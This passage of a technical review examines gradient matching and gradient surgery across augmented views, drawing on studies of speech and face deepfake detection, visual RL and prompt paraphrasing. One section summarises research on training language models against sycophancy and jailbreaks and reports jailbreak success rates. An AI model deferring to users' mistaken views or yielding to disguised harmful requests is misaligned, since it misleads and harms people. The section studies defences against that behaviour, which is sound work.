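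$$g' = (1, 0) + 0.4\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), \qquad \tilde{g}' = (-0.5, 1) + 0.5\,(1, 0) = (0, 1).$$

Each edited gradient is perpendicular to the other view's original gradient, so a small step along it leaves the other view's loss unchanged to first order.

The combined step is (0.8, 1.4) with PCGrad and (0.5, 1) without it. The step without PCGrad has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so ordinary training would also have lowered both losses. Two views can therefore conflict without their combined step harming either of them. Harm requires a larger imbalance between the gradients. If $\tilde{g}$ is (-2, 1), for example, the ordinary step is (-1, 1), which raises the loss on the original. PCGrad changes the step to (0.2, 1.4), which lowers both losses.

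With only two views, the result of PCGrad is always a weighted sum of the original gradients. If $k$ is their cosine, which is negative when they conflict, then

$$g' + \tilde{g}' = \Big(1 - k\,\frac{\|\tilde{g}\|}{\|g\|}\Big)\, g + \Big(1 - k\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|\tilde{g}\|}\Big)\, \tilde{g}.$$

The weights in the first example are 1.5 and 1.4. PCGrad therefore takes the same step as ordinary training with different weights on the two losses, and gives more weight to the view with the shorter gradient. It can also lengthen the step, here by 44%, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

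Surgery can change where training ends, although it adds nothing to the loss. In the earlier one-weight model $f = wx$, with views 1 and 0.9 and the label 0.95, the two views' loss gradients have opposite signs whenever $w$ lies between 0.95 and about 1.056. In one dimension, opposite signs mean a cosine of -1, so PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero and training stops as soon as $w$ enters that range. Ordinary training continues to about 0.997, where the summed loss is lowest. In a network with millions of weights, the cosine will hardly ever be exactly -1, but when it is close, PCGrad still removes most of both gradients.

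### Real and fake speech

Truong and colleagues applied gradient surgery directly to an input and its augmentation, training models to decide whether a recording contains real or synthetic speech. Each training batch held five recordings and an augmented copy of each, and PCGrad edited the two gradients whenever they conflicted. The main augmentation, RawBoost, distorts the raw sound wave.

In ordinary training on these paired batches, the gradients conflicted in about 25% of iterations. The loss on the augmented copies was higher and had a larger gradient, so the copies tended to dominate the update. With PCGrad, conflicts were about half as common.

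The table gives equal error rates before and after adding PCGrad. The equal error rate is the error rate at the decision threshold where the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of real recordings it flags as fake. The three test sets contain attacks and recording conditions absent from the training data.

| Detector | Augmentation | 21DF | In-the-Wild | FoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
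| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | RawBoost | 2.11% → 1.81% | 7.97% → 6.48% | 5.31% → 4.47% |
| XLSR-AASIST | RawBoost | 1.87% → 2.13% | 6.20% → 5.42% | 4.60% → 3.04% |
| XLSR-Mamba | RawBoost | 2.31% → 1.74% | 7.62% → 6.43% | 5.39% → 4.86% |
| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | Background noise and echo | 5.45% → 3.81% | 23.04% → 19.43% | 12.02% → 8.05% |
| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | All of these | 1.78% → 1.63% | 8.10% → 7.19% | 2.83% → 2.91% |

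The error fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons and rose for XLSR-AASIST on 21DF and for the combined augmentations on FoR. Truong and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the 15 comparisons come from five pairs of trained models, so they are not 15 independent tests. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because the results were consistent across three architectures. The choice of augmentation mattered more than surgery. On In-the-Wild, ordinary training produced about a third as much error with RawBoost as with background noise and echo.

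Some of PCGrad's gain may come from repairing a problem introduced by the paired batches. Storing a gradient for each view roughly doubles memory use, so Truong and colleagues cut the batch from 20 samples to 10. XLSR-Mamba's error on In-the-Wild was 6.70% in the original work, which used unpaired batches. It rose to 7.62% with paired batches and fell to 6.43% with PCGrad. PCGrad's error was therefore 1.19 percentage points lower than with paired batches alone, but only 0.27 points lower than in the original work, where other settings also differed.

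More agreement did not bring better results. Truong and colleagues also tried GradVac, which steers the cosine between the gradients towards a positive target even when they don't conflict. It had a higher error than PCGrad on all three test sets, including 7.09% against 6.48% on In-the-Wild. A third method, CAGrad, maximises the smaller of the two improvements while staying close to the ordinary step. It had a lower error than PCGrad on FoR, at 4.23%, but not on the other two test sets.

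XLSR-Conformer-TCM reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 4 with PCGrad and at epoch 14 without it, which is 71% fewer epochs. Truong and colleagues report a speed-up of 43% but don't show the calculation. The figure fits their statement that PCGrad doubles the computation per iteration, because 4 epochs with PCGrad then take as much computation as 8 ordinary ones, and 8 is 43% less than 14. But both runs continued for seven epochs after their best one, so PCGrad saved no computation over the whole run. Its 11 epochs were equivalent to 22 ordinary ones, and the run without it took 21.

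### Several augmentations at once

With more than two views, one unusual augmentation can dominate the update. CG2A, a 2023 method, addresses this for agents that choose actions from camera images. *Improving Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Conflict-aware Gradient Agreement Augmentation*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, reports that combining augmentations made training unstable and that gradients from different augmentations often had negative cosine similarity.

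CG2A computes one gradient for the original image and one for each of three augmented copies, and then makes two changes:

- It weights each gradient by its inner product with the sum of all four, so gradients that agree with the rest count for more.
- It compares the gradients weight by weight. Where all four have the same sign, it keeps the entries. Elsewhere it multiplies them by a random factor between 0.22 and 0.28.

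The second change works on individual weights, so it can act even when the cosine between two gradients is positive. It reduces each conflicting gradient entry to about a quarter of its value. Liu and colleagues report that setting these entries to zero limited the agents' performance.

They tested the parts separately on four simulated control tasks, such as making a walker stand, with videos replacing the background, the ground and the shadows. The averages below are over the four tasks:

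| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline with small random shifts | 149 |
| With combined augmentations | 431 |
| With combined augmentations and reweighting | 520 |
| With combined augmentations and damping of conflicts | 726 |
| Full CG2A | 802 |

Damping raised the reward on every task by far more than the spread across runs. On walking, for example, it rose from 274 ± 78 to 619 ± 38. All the agents from the second row onwards were trained with the same augmentations, so new training data can't explain the difference. The ablation is therefore the cleanest evidence here that editing conflicting updates can help.

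The full version beat earlier methods on five of six tasks with these backgrounds. The exception was walking, where SGQN, a saliency-guided method, scored 739 against 687. In a milder test with random colours, Liu and colleagues' own table shows an earlier method, SODA, ahead on balancing a pole, with 949 against 856, although they claim the best result on every task.

The agents learned in one fixed simulation from 500,000 interaction steps. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of training is unusually sensitive to strong augmentation. Gradient surgery may therefore help more here than in ordinary classification.

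### Fake photographs from two sources

Different types of training data can also produce conflicting gradients. A detector of fake faces can learn from existing fakes or from new ones synthesised during training, often by blending real photographs. In *Suppressing Gradient Conflict for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CG2A, found that using both types could be worse than using one.

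Blending real photographs into a fake one changes the correct label from real to fake, so this isn't augmentation in the sense used elsewhere. The study shows the effects conflicting updates can have, but it doesn't test whether two views of one example should produce similar updates.

CS-DFD combines gradient surgery with a penalty. The surgery solves the same optimisation problem as CAGrad. The penalty is the negative cosine similarity between the two loss gradients, and it applies only to a few extra layers placed before the classifier.

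The fair baseline is ordinary training on the same mixture of fakes. Against that baseline, CS-DFD raised AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real image, by 3.9 points on each of three networks, averaged over four datasets from outside the training source. On the original source, AUC rose from 90.66% to 97.89% for the larger of two vision transformers, but only from 98.17% to 98.44% for the smaller one. The tables don't report how much results varied across runs.

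The ablation suggests much larger gains, about 30 points on one dataset from either part alone. But its baseline scores are identical to those of the detector trained without synthesised fakes, so the gains include the benefit of adding those fakes to the training data.

The penalty also does less than its definition suggests. Differentiating a cosine between gradients requires second derivatives, which Liu and colleagues replace with products of first derivatives. If $g_i$ and $s_i$ are the entries for weight $i$ in the gradients from the original and the synthesised fakes, their published formula gives the update direction

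$$(g_i + s_i)\left(1 - \tau\,\frac{g_i s_i}{\|g\|\,\|s\|}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.01.$$

The fraction always lies between -1 and 1, so the penalty changes each weight's update by at most 1%. Unexpectedly, it slightly enlarges the update where the two entries disagree and shrinks it where they agree. If the code follows this formula, the gains probably come almost entirely from the surgery and the extra layers.

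### Different phrasings of a prompt

Paraphrases serve as augmentations for language models, as crops and flips do for images. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four models on several phrasings of each example and computed a separate loss gradient for each phrasing. The training data covered 48 datasets, and the main test used 11 others with unfamiliar tasks.

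On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the gradients from different phrasings mostly agreed as whole vectors. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.543, and the least similar pair averaged 0.294, so PCGrad would have had little to edit. But for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs.

The two findings are compatible because the cosine depends mostly on the largest entries. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, but opposite signs on half of the weights. The percentage of weights with conflicting signs also tends to rise with the number of phrasings, because each added phrasing can introduce a conflict. Five phrasings with random signs would conflict on 94% of weights, so 57% still reflects considerable agreement.

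Sadrieh also found that averaging the gradients shortened them by about 20%, and took this as a cost of interference. The loss of length follows almost entirely from the cosine. For $T$ gradients of equal length with mean cosine $c$, the length of the average relative to each gradient is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)\,c}{T}}.$$

With $T = 5$ and $c = 0.543$, this is 0.80, a 20% reduction in length. Some of that reduction may be harmless, since averaging should remove whatever is specific to one wording.

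Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, sets the smallest 20% of entries in each gradient to zero. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total across phrasings and averages only the entries with that sign. If three phrasings give the entries 3, 1 and -2, the ordinary average is about 0.67. The positive entries have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES averages 3 and 1 and gets 2. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops random entries instead of the smallest.

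This is nearly the opposite of CG2A, which would shrink all three entries to about a quarter and get an average of about 0.17. CG2A takes smaller steps on weights where the gradients conflict, and the other method takes larger ones. Both have reported gains, so it is hard to say that either works because it resolves conflict in the right way.

The table compares Prompt-TIES with two kinds of ordinary training. One shuffles all phrasings and examples freely, and the other uses the same batches as Prompt-TIES but averages the gradients. The score measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The variance measures how much the score on one example changes between phrasings, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It covers only examples that the model solves in at least one phrasing.

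| Model | Score: shuffled | Score: same batches | Score: Prompt-TIES | Variance: shuffled | Variance: same batches | Variance: Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 52.2 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

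On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance. It lowered accuracy by about half a point compared with training on the same batches without merging, and by 2.2 points on the small Llama model compared with shuffling. In the results table, shuffling is also more accurate than gradient merging on Qwen3-0.6B, which contradicts the statement in the thesis text that merging was the most accurate approach on that model.

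The size of the gain in stability depends on the measure. The thesis counts an example as solved if its score reaches 0.375, which gives a 44% reduction on the small Llama model. If only a perfect score counts, the reduction is 25%. When the model just has to rank a fixed set of answers, the variance falls only from 0.170 to 0.151 on the small Llama model and hardly at all on the small Qwen model. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides real instability, because a model can rank the right answer slightly above the others but write something else. That is plausible, but it also means that much of the gain may be in how the model writes its answer.

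Stability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Sadrieh examined the six questions on which the shuffled Llama model changed its answer most often across seven phrasings. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every phrasing on four of them, but on one of those four the answer was always wrong. Overall, it gave 29 correct answers out of 42, compared with 20 for the shuffled model. This comparison favours Prompt-TIES, because almost any other model would look more stable on questions chosen for the shuffled model's instability.

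The two larger models are the exception. On Llama3.1-8B the variance fell by about a quarter, but another method did better, and on Qwen3-8B it did not fall at all. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, and suggests that LoRA updates don't share a common coordinate system, so comparing their signs weight by weight is unreliable. That problem is known from merging separately trained adapters, but here all the gradients come from one adapter at one moment. The larger models were also much steadier to begin with, and Sadrieh did not train Qwen3-8B's output layer, so the reason is still unclear.

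### Why the other prompt methods did not transfer

The thesis also tested two losses meant to produce agreement across phrasings without editing gradients. One of them, PPCL, penalises differences between the model's output distributions for different phrasings. On familiar tasks, the small Llama model's average divergence was 0.024 with PPCL, compared with 0.026 for ordinary training on the same type of batch. On unfamiliar tasks, PPCL's divergence was higher, at 0.088 against 0.081. The model's outputs had become more consistent on the phrasings and tasks it had seen, but this consistency didn't extend to new ones. PPCL gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama3.1-8B, at 0.022, but the highest on Qwen3-0.6B.

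CoIN, the contrastive method, pulls together the model's internal representations of different phrasings of one example and pushes apart those of different examples. It takes each representation from the last word of the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it answers a new question. CoIN separated same-example pairs from different-example pairs well at that position. But on the Llama models, it separated them no better than ordinary shuffled training did at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start writing.

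Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt. The separation there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 on the two small models to 0.61 on both. Stability did not improve, however, and the score on Qwen3-0.6B fell by 4.4 points, so the position of the loss was not the only problem. Across methods, better separation at the end of the prompt was associated with higher scores, but increasing the separation directly did not raise scores.

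### Would better tuning do as well?

The main objection to gradient surgery comes from multi-task learning. According to Sadrieh, two large 2022 studies, one by Kurin and colleagues and one by Xin and colleagues, found that ordinary training with tuned task weights matches the specialised methods. On this view, the reported gains come from poorly tuned baselines.

The objection is stronger when there are only two views, because each PCGrad step is then exactly equivalent to an ordinary step with different loss weights. In the speech experiments, the augmented copies had the longer gradients. If a copy's gradient is three times as long as the original's and their cosine is -0.2, PCGrad multiplies the original's loss by 1.6 and the copy's by about 1.07. Giving the original more weight throughout training might have a similar effect, but Truong and colleagues did not try this. They kept each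 detector's published training settings, although they had halved the batch.

CG2A offers a partial answer. Damping conflicts alone helped much more than reweighting alone, so in that setting damping had an effect that this form of reweighting did not. But a formula chose the weights, and a search over fixed weights could have found better ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues also used a grid search to set the damping range, and took most other settings from earlier work on single augmentations. CS-DFD doesn't rule out better fixed weights either, since the ordinary training it was compared with gave both sources equal weight.

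The thesis comes closest to answering the objection. Sadrieh tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and for the two competing losses, but not for Prompt-TIES or Prompt-DARE, which got the median of the other methods' learning rates, so any advantage from tuning should have gone to the baselines. Ordinary shuffling scored higher than both merging methods on all four models, which supports the critics. But merging was more stable on the two small models. It reached a variance of 0.063 on Llama and 0.056 on Qwen, while the lowest variances without merging were 0.103 and 0.111.

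Even so, Sadrieh tuned the learning rate for ordinary training on a single phrasing per dataset, and did not tune it separately for the baseline that used the same batches as Prompt-TIES. The thesis also reports no repeated training runs. Its significance tests resample the test questions, which shows whether two particular trained models differ but not whether retraining would give the same ranking.

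## Does matching gradients add anything to matching predictions?

We have little evidence that matching gradients adds anything to matching predictions, mainly because few experiments have added a gradient term to a model already trained to match predictions. The clearest gain over prediction matching comes from a method that compares how features contribute to an output and doesn't require differentiating twice.

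A gradient penalty has to outperform the baseline of prediction matching, which has the same aim and much more evidence to support it. Prediction matching also adds almost no computation, because training on two views already computes both sets of outputs.

### The usual losses

Let $p$ and $\tilde{p}$ be the class probabilities that a model gives to the original and the augmented copy. The most common penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

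$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p}) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{\tilde{p}_i},$$

which is zero only when all the probabilities match. Its value depends on the order of the views. For the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both views with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + \tilde{p})$:

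$$\mathrm{JS}(p, \tilde{p}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, m).$$

Here it is 0.063. It can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so one badly mismatched pair can't dominate a batch.

The squared distance between logits can be large even when the KL divergence is almost zero. For example, the logits (10, 0) and (20, 0) both give the first class a probability above 99.99%, but their squared distance is 100. A logit penalty therefore still affects confident predictions. It also penalises differences that don't change the probabilities, such as the difference between (2, 0) and (5, 3).

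A weaker option is to match only the losses. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) penalise $(\sqrt{\ell(x)} - \sqrt{\ell(\tilde{x})})^2$, which does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Matching losses also works when an augmentation changes the correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, whereas matching predictions would train the model to give both digits the same answer. In their test on 6s and 9s, a larger weight on the KL penalty, which matches predictions, lowered accuracy.

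### How strong the baseline is

The main studies of the baseline date from 2021 and 2022. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, trained image classifiers on several augmented views of each image at once. Their penalty averages the KL divergence over all pairs of views. The table gives accuracy with 16 views per image on CIFAR-100 and 8 on ImageNet:

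| Network and dataset | One view | Several views | Several views and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

Gradient matching accounted for somewhat less than half of the total gain on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is solid, since each setting was run five times and the spread was about 0.1 points with several views. The ImageNet results come from single runs. On CIFAR-100, the gain stayed about the same for wider and deeper networks.

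To test whether each view's prediction has to agree or only their average, Botev and colleagues also averaged the 16 views' logits before computing the loss. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 64.3%, because a few confident views can make the average correct even when the others are wrong. Adding the KL penalty raised it to 75.9%, the same as with separate losses.

Wang and colleagues compared six penalties, with three runs each and eight candidate weights. None was best in every test, but the squared distance between logits did best overall. A cosine penalty on the outputs did worse. On rotated digits, it left robustness almost unchanged but lowered the invariance score from 58.3 to 29.1.

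Their invariance score, which counts how often an image's nearest neighbours are transformed copies of it, can also be low for a model that treats those copies consistently. If a model gives every handwritten 7 the same output, however the image is altered, it is perfectly consistent, but each image's nearest neighbours are arbitrary and the score is low. A test of gradient penalties should therefore also count how often the predicted class changes when an image is transformed.

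### Slopes without a gradient penalty

Prediction matching can constrain input gradients too, if training compares predictions at enough nearby points. Take the gap $h(x) = f(Tx) - f(x)$ from earlier, and add random noise $\delta$ to the original before applying the augmentation. If each entry of the noise is independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the gap is already small, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x + \delta)^2\big] \approx h(x)^2 + \sigma^2 \, \|\nabla h(x)\|^2.$$

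The last term is a squared-distance penalty on the two input gradients, including the back-transformation. For example, if the gap is zero but its gradient has length 2, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an average penalty of 0.04. A single noise sample gives only a rough estimate of the term, while double backpropagation computes it exactly. So a model may learn faster or more steadily with an explicit input-gradient penalty, but to this approximation the penalty doesn't train it towards anything new. The argument doesn't extend to parameter gradients, because outputs can agree throughout a region even when the activations behind them differ.

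An adversarial attack checks slopes in a more targeted way, since it usually follows the input gradient of the loss. Adversarial training searches for a small perturbation of each input that raises the loss, then trains the model to classify the perturbed input correctly. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two augmented views separately and penalised the JS divergence between the resulting predictions. They compared this with matching the predictions before the attack, using the same augmentations and the same network on CIFAR-10:

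| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| With predictions matched before the attack | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| With predictions matched after the attack | 86.45% | 56.38% |

Matching before the attack helped on clean images but hurt under attack, so the choice of points to compare can matter more than the choice of divergence. Matching after the attack gained only 1.2 points. Tack and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, from 44.86% to 56.38%, but that baseline used only random crops and flips, and stronger augmentation alone accounts for about 10 of the 11.5 points.

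### What a fair test would hold fixed

To find out whether a gradient term adds anything, we can train with the objective

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda_P D_P + \lambda_G D_G,$$

where $D_P$ compares predictions and $D_G$ compares gradients. The question is whether the best model with both penalties beats the best model with $\lambda_G = 0$. Both should use the same augmentations, and each needs several training runs.

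The two methods also have to be compared at equal compute. Matching the gradients of a logit difference takes about 2.5 times as much compute as plain training on two views, by the operation counts given earlier. The baseline could use that compute to train on five views per image, which might itself improve accuracy. This check could follow the example of Tack and colleagues, who halved the number of training steps to offset the compute used by the second view and found that accuracy under attack stayed almost the same.

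Tuning can also bias the comparison, since trying five values of each weight gives 25 models with the gradient term and only five without it. The best of 25 would tend to look better by luck alone, so the baseline should also get 25 trials, perhaps with different learning rates. A run that penalises only the size of the gradients would help show how much of any gain comes from flattening the model.

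Published tests of whether gradient matching adds anything to prediction matching are hard to find. In the most direct one, a small Grad-CAM study, Lee and Cho removed the map term but kept the label-matching term, and found a difference smaller than the spread across runs. In their main experiments, Joo and colleagues compared their input-gradient penalty with other ways of stabilising gradients, and Charpiat and colleagues compared their parameter-gradient penalty with training without it. Neither result shows what the penalty would add to prediction matching.

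### Matching contributions to a logit

Logit Attribution Matching (LAM) lies between matching outputs and matching gradients. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) introduced it for classifiers that have to work in new settings. If the last layer is linear and $a_u$ is the activation of feature $u$, the logit for class $y$ (leaving out the bias) is

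$$z_y(x) = \sum_u w_{uy}\, a_u(x).$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. For a pair of views with label $y$, LAM penalises

$$\sum_u \big(w_{uy}\, a_u(x) - w_{uy}\, a_u(\tilde{x})\big)^2.$$

The weight $w_{uy}$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to the feature, so each contribution is an activation multiplied by a gradient. Because this gradient is already stored as a last-layer weight, LAM doesn't need double backpropagation. The activations are also the logit's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, so LAM matches that part of the parameter gradient too, giving more weight to features that affect the logit strongly.

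Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1 on the original but 1 and 3 on the copy. The logit is 4 on both views, so matching logits gives no penalty, while LAM gives a penalty of 8. More generally, let $d_u$ be the change in feature $u$'s contribution between the views, $\bar{d}$ the average change and $m$ the number of features. Then

$$\sum_u d_u^2 = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_u d_u\Big)^2 + \sum_u (d_u - \bar{d})^2.$$

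The term with $1/m$ is the squared difference between the two logits, scaled down. The other term measures how unevenly the contributions changed. Comparing LAM with a penalty on the same logit alone is therefore close to the with-and-without test described above, although one weight controls both parts of LAM.

The theory behind LAM divides what produces an image into causal factors, which determine the label, and everything else, such as the background. It assumes that the same factors produce images and labels in the same way everywhere, but that the mix of factors can change between settings. A model that minimises the training loss will then also minimise the loss in a new setting if three conditions hold:

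- It gives the same prediction whenever the causal factors are the same.
- Different causal factors almost always produce different images.
- The new setting has no causal factors that were absent from training.

The theorem concerns only predictions, so it supports prediction matching as much as it supports LAM.

LAM assumes less about the augmentation, which has to preserve only the information about the labelled class. For example, pasting a zebra onto a new background may remove a bird that was behind the zebra. A penalty on all the classes would then discourage the model from recognising the bird.

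The experiments covered five datasets, with three runs per method and a tuned weight for each penalty. RandAugment applies random rotations, colour changes and similar transformations. Targeted augmentation uses knowledge of the dataset, for example by pasting animals onto photographs from other locations. The scores are averages over the five datasets under new conditions and combine accuracy with an F1 score for the wildlife photographs.

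| Training | RandAugment | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| KL divergence | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| JS divergence | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Squared distance, all logits | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Squared distance, all features | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Squared distance, correct class's logit | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| LAM | 78.2 | 81.1 |

LAM scored 1.4 and 1.1 points higher than matching the correct class's logit alone. The gain was clearest on the wildlife photographs, at 2.3 and 2.7 points, with standard deviations of at most 0.4. But on tumour slides with targeted augmentation, JS matching did better than LAM, at 94.8% compared with 93.5%.

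Another test pasted a second, unlabelled animal into each wildlife photograph. With targeted augmentation, matching all the logits scored 23.9, matching only the correct class's logit scored 28.8, and LAM scored 29.8. Most of LAM's advantage over matching all the logits in this test came from matching only the correct class, and about one point came from matching contributions.

This is still the best evidence that matching the basis of a prediction can help beyond matching the prediction itself. But it applies only to the last layer, and contributions to a single logit have the same weakness as single-logit gradients. Adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights changes the contributions without changing any of the probabilities.

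### Language models

For language models, the most relevant comparison is between matching outputs and matching activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to an altered prompt as they would to the original. Some alterations added a user's mistaken opinion, which models often defer to (sycophancy). Others were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model fulfils it.

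To match predictions, fine-tuning trains the model to answer the altered prompt as it answered the original. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions for the two prompts, plus a constant, when the original prompt's distribution is held fixed.

At the activation level, the penalty is the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, again with the original prompt's activations held fixed. It covers every layer but only the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because matching every position made training unstable.

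A preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, suggested that activation matching could be powerful. Copying the original prompt's activations into the model while it read the altered prompt raised how often it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. When trained to produce similar activations itself, the model avoided sycophancy only 64% of the time.

Across the models tested, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Output matching was much better against jailbreaks, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a run that used both methods:

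| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Adding activation matching to output matching gave no clear benefit. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the output loss dominated the combined training, because the best weight for activation matching was only 0.0001, compared with 1 for output matching. They used the settings that had worked best for each method on its own, so a better balance between the two might still help.

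The two penalties seem to change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, the activations on the two prompts moved further apart. Training it to match activations barely reduced the output loss.

None of this tests gradient matching, because activation matching leaves out the backward signal that parameter gradients also contain, and Irpan and colleagues did not try a gradient penalty. The nearest comparison is in Sadrieh's 2026 thesis, where merging gradients across phrasings gave more stable answers than an output-consistency loss on two small models, but less stable answers on Llama3.1-8B.

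## When does a model agree with itself and still decide wrongly?

A model can have identical gradients on every view and still be wrong, because all the views may contain the same misleading cue. Agreement can also be the wrong goal if the augmentation removes the evidence for the label. And training can greatly change a model's input gradients or attribution maps without changing its decisions, so a low penalty on them may have little to do with how the model decides.

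### A hospital's mark on the scan

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites models that relied on hospital tags in chest X-rays when diagnosing pneumonia.

Suppose hospital A puts a small bright mark in the lower left corner of its scans and hospital B does not. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients come from A and 90% of the healthy ones from B. Let $m$ be the average brightness of the mark's pixels minus that of the pixels around them, so that it is 1 with the mark and 0 without it. The classifier

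$$f(x) = 10\,m(x) - 5$$

calls a patient sick when the result is positive. It is right on 90% of the training scans and ignores the lungs.

Brightening the scan adds the same amount to every pixel, which cancels in $m$, so the output doesn't change. With a 25-pixel mark, a 75-pixel surrounding patch, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each pixel, the output typically moves by about 0.1, which is far too little to change a decision. The input gradient is the same for every scan, so the gradients of two views have a cosine similarity of 1 and a squared difference of 0.

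Comparing parameter gradients does not catch the error either. Suppose the model also has a lung feature $l$, which also measures a difference in brightness, but gives it a weight of zero. The output's parameter gradient is then $(l, m, 1)$, which brightening does not change and mild noise barely changes. The loss gradients on the two views point in almost the same direction, so gradient surgery would not edit them.

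Noise could even make matters worse. If the signs of disease are faint textures, noise obscures them more than it obscures a bright mark, so a penalty for treating noisy views differently would push the model towards relying on the mark. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a related finding by Moayeri and colleagues, who showed that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features when the perturbations to the relevant features are too small to break the spurious correlation.

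A flip would expose this classifier because it moves the mark to a corner the classifier doesn't use. The output changes from 5 to -5, and the two input gradients have no pixels in common after the back-transformation. But a convolutional network could learn to detect the mark in either corner, which would remove the mismatch. Cropping out the corner with the mark would expose both models, though it may also cut off part of a lung.

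The best augmentation for this purpose adds or removes the mark and keeps the label. Removing the mark changes the output from 5 to -5, so an output penalty detects the problem. With $l = 1$, the parameter gradient changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.82. The raw input gradient doesn't change, so an input-gradient penalty would detect the problem only with the correct back-transformation, which sets the second gradient to zero on the pixels that the augmentation overwrote.

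Huang and colleagues analyse this remedy in a linear model. In a simple version, the label is a relevant feature $x$ plus noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature $s$ is the label plus noise of variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives $s$ a weight of 0.99 and $x$ a weight of 0.01, so the model is nearly useless on test data where $s$ is always zero. If the augmentation changes $s$ at random, a consistency penalty on the outputs pushes the weight of $s$ towards zero.

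Weaker changes to the shortcut can help too. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes an experiment that added a synthetic spurious feature to photographs of cats and dogs. Moving the feature to random positions during training made it harder to learn and improved test accuracy, even though the feature stayed in the images.

All of this requires someone to know or guess what the shortcut is. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) illustrates this with a toy example in which robust and spurious features play similar roles in producing the training data, so a model trained on that data alone can't distinguish them.

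A contrastive term, like the one in CGC, helps in a narrower case. It would penalise the classifier above for having the same map on every scan. But if staff place the mark by hand, its position varies between patients. The term then rewards a model that follows the mark, because the model's maps match within each pair and differ between scans. Contrastive training can also create the problem. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) gives a toy setting in which common augmentations during contrastive pretraining make a later classifier rely more on the spurious feature.

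### Correcting the map

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little support on real scans for the idea that training a model to use the right part of an image improves both its accuracy and its saliency maps. They had set out to confirm this improvement, which should occur if the model generalises badly because it uses the wrong part.

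Two X-ray tasks included a deliberate shortcut. In one, the model had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of the two imaging sites. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from one of the two directions. The test sets reversed these correlations. Masks marked the relevant region with boxes around the signs of pneumonia and, on the heart scans, a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

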